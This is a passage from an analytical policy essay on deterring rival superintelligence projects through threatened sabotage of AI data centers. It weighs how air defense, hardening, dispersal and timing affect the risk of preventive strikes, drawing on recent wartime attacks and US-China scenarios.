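### Air defense, stronger buildings and dispersal

Air defense lowers the attacker's chance of success, and the effect grows with the number of sites the attacker must disable. Suppose the attacker needs to shut three sites to cause a six-month delay. With an 80 percent chance at each, it has about a 51 percent chance of shutting all three. If better defenses cut the chance at each site to 50 percent, the chance of shutting all three falls to 12.5 percent. This assumes the three attacks are independent, which may be too favorable to the defender, because the sites could easily share a weakness.

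Partial success would be a very bad result for the attacker. If it has a 50 percent chance of shutting down each site, it has a 75 percent chance of shutting down only one or two of the three. It would then face retaliation for attacking another country, having gained a delay of only two to four months.

The attacker could compensate with more drones or with missiles, but a bigger attack is harder to deny and more likely to kill people. Using more hidden drones would also require more cargo and helpers, giving the defender more chances to find them. Air defense can therefore make an attacker less willing to strike as well as less able. The size of this effect depends on how well the defense works, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even costly protection may not be reliable against sustained attacks by cheap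 drones or against a loss of outside power.

Hardening a data center shortens the outage after a strike. If stronger construction saved the chips and cut repairs from 12 months to 3, losing half of a developer's capacity would delay a long project by 1.5 months instead of 6.

That benefit is greatest for a country that can't easily replace its chips. Under export controls, a Chinese developer would have more reason than an American competitor to fortify its chips, even if it had no plan to dominate anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja treat fortification combined with a refusal to be transparent as evidence of hostile intent, so a cautious Chinese company could look dangerous just because its chips were hard to replace.

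Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat does some good even when a rival hardens its data centers, because hardening takes resources that would otherwise go into research. The delay probably matters more than the expense. If a developer waited years for underground buildings, the threat would have slowed it without an attack.

Dispersal reduces the share of capacity that a developer would lose in an attack on one site. The United States has several large developers with campuses in different states, but China may concentrate its capacity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will gather its scarcer chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up with the American ones. China's leading project could then lose most of its capacity in an attack on one cluster, while an attack on one American campus would not damage the other American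 developers' capacity.

China might then be more exposed to MAIM than the United States, although MAIM is supposed to restrain the country leading in AI. CSIS also expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses. American intelligence might therefore know where China's big clusters are but not which one houses the project it is worried about.

Better computer security is also a form of protection, but it can shift the threat toward more dangerous weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the October 2026 paper on the AI race with a third author, discussed this earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of a ballistic attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. They expect that threat to weaken too in the long run, because better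 algorithms and multi-site training will make big data centers less necessary.

### Does protection make a crisis safer?

Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centers in remote places and computer security below the highest level, so that rivals can see what is going on and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. Supporters of the race, in Delaney's view, should want hardened data centers, multi-site training and a credible American promise of severe retaliation.

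The case against protection is that it removes the restraint on a country seeking dominance. If losing a campus delays a developer by two months instead of a year, the developer has little reason to slow down or let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an "opaque, heavily hardened race" to end in panic and uncontrolled escalation. They suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI program, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, a government that could still carry out limited sabotage would have an alternative to war.

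The case for protection is that it reduces the temptation to strike first. Suppose a government receives an alarming but uncertain report that its rival has fully automated AI research. If one attack could delay the rival by a year, officials would feel pressure to order it before the chance disappeared. If the attack would delay the rival by only two months, they would lose much less by waiting for better information. The victim might also respond more calmly to a small delay. Mazarr's proposal to combine protected data centers with a promise not to attack rests on similar reasoning.

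The choice between these arguments depends largely on how often the alarms would be true. A weak threat could be disastrous if one country really were about to gain control over all the others. But governments know little about each other's AI projects, so false alarms seem likely to be more common than real ones, at least for now, and that favors protection.

A government convinced of the danger could still attack despite the protection, by striking more sites or using heavier weapons, especially if protection had closed off the quieter options. Protection may therefore make attacks less frequent but more destructive.

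A modest level of protection might avoid the worst of this. Nets, interceptor drones and copies of checkpoints at a distant site would help against a small attack or a terrorist group, while a great power willing to use missiles could still wreck the building. That would preserve some of the vulnerability that Hendrycks and his co-authors want. But it would also limit their threat to an open attack with heavy weapons, which is the least credible kind because it would be so likely to start a war.

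### The danger while defenses are unfinished

Data centers are easy to see from orbit, so a rival could watch many of the defenses being built. If it thought it might have to attack someday, it would have a reason to attack before the defenses were ready.

For example, suppose an attack today could shut down half of a developer's capacity for a year, but the same number of strikes would shut down only a sixth once the developer had spread its chips over more sites. Waiting would reduce the delay the attacker could cause from six months to two. Rendall and his co-authors call the general problem a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer frighten its rivals.

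American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, but decided against it. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither China nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time. Because China and the United States both have them today, they would have even more reason not to attack each other.

Governments also tend to be able to attack AI projects before they are willing to. A government could do the most damage years before superintelligence, when its rival had fewer chips and chip factories mattered most, but it would then have little evidence to justify a war. By the time it was frightened enough to act, the rival might have only a few months of work left. In the example with three months of work left, losing half the sites delays the project by 3 months instead of 6, so a late attack may not achieve much. This timing lowers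 the danger of an attack during construction but does not remove it.

The danger would be greater if one country finished protecting its data centers first. They would be fairly safe from retaliation in kind, so its threats against the other country's data centers would be more credible. The exposed country might fear that its rival was preparing to attack, even if the rival only wanted to protect itself from drones.

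Governments could reduce this risk by protecting their data centers at a similar pace and explaining what they were building. Starting with measures that take effect quickly would also help. A developer can send a checkpoint to another region within hours, while an underground campus takes years to build, which gives a suspicious rival time to speculate about its purpose.

### From wartime strikes to the United States and China

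The attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine are good evidence that a nearby enemy can damage data centers during a war, but much weaker evidence about a threat between the United States and China in peacetime.

Distance is the most obvious difference. To attack Indiana with drones, China would probably have to hide them nearby first, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb. China also has long-range missiles, but Delaney notes that it apparently can't use them for a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American officials would have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed, without being sure that only a data center was under attack.

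A threat against American-owned data centers abroad is more credible than one against data centers on the American mainland, because those abroad are easier to reach and attacking them is less provocative. Brookings argues that the United States should decide which kinds of AI work it can safely place in which countries, and notes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data center's physical safety. An attack in the Gulf would do little to delay American companies' most important training runs if they keep those runs at home, but moving a large share of them abroad would give rivals a valuable target that is relatively safe to attack.

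Nuclear weapons make it even harder to generalize from recent attacks. India and Pakistan are a closer comparison than Russia and Ukraine because India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. They exchanged missile and drone strikes for several days in May 2025 without using those weapons, which shows that limited attacks between nuclear powers are possible. But a few days of fighting between two old enemies is weak evidence about a Chinese attack on an American campus worth tens of billions of dollars.

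A state's willingness to attack depends most on whether it is already at war. A state that attacked first in peacetime would risk a war, while Russia, Ukraine and Iran were already fighting one.

A war over Taiwan would make the comparison much closer. Rendall and colleagues point out that factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

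Such a war would probably lengthen outages, because damaged data centers would need chips that Taiwan might no longer be able to supply. If replacing the chips took two years instead of one, losing half of a developer's capacity would delay a long project by 12 months instead of 6. Both countries would then be more able to harm each other's AI projects and have fewer reasons to hold back. But by then the threat would be part of an ordinary war that it was too late to prevent.

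The attackers' aims were also different. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the strikes on Yandex to have little effect on the global AI race because Russia is, by a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate, as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Ukraine had no superintelligence project to stop, so the small confirmed delay doesn't show how much a state could achieve by repeatedly attacking the same AI project. Ukraine also never had to decide whether Yandex was close enough to a breakthrough to justify an attack, a judgment that Arnold, in AI Frontiers, regards as the central difficulty.

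The strikes also can't show whether a rival would give in to a threat, because no attacker demanded an end to an AI project. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter fully automated AI research, not the construction of data centers, so the fact that American companies have kept building larger campuses since the proposal was published doesn't prove it wrong. No government is publicly known to have faced a specific threat of attack over such research, so nobody knows whether a threat would make one stop.
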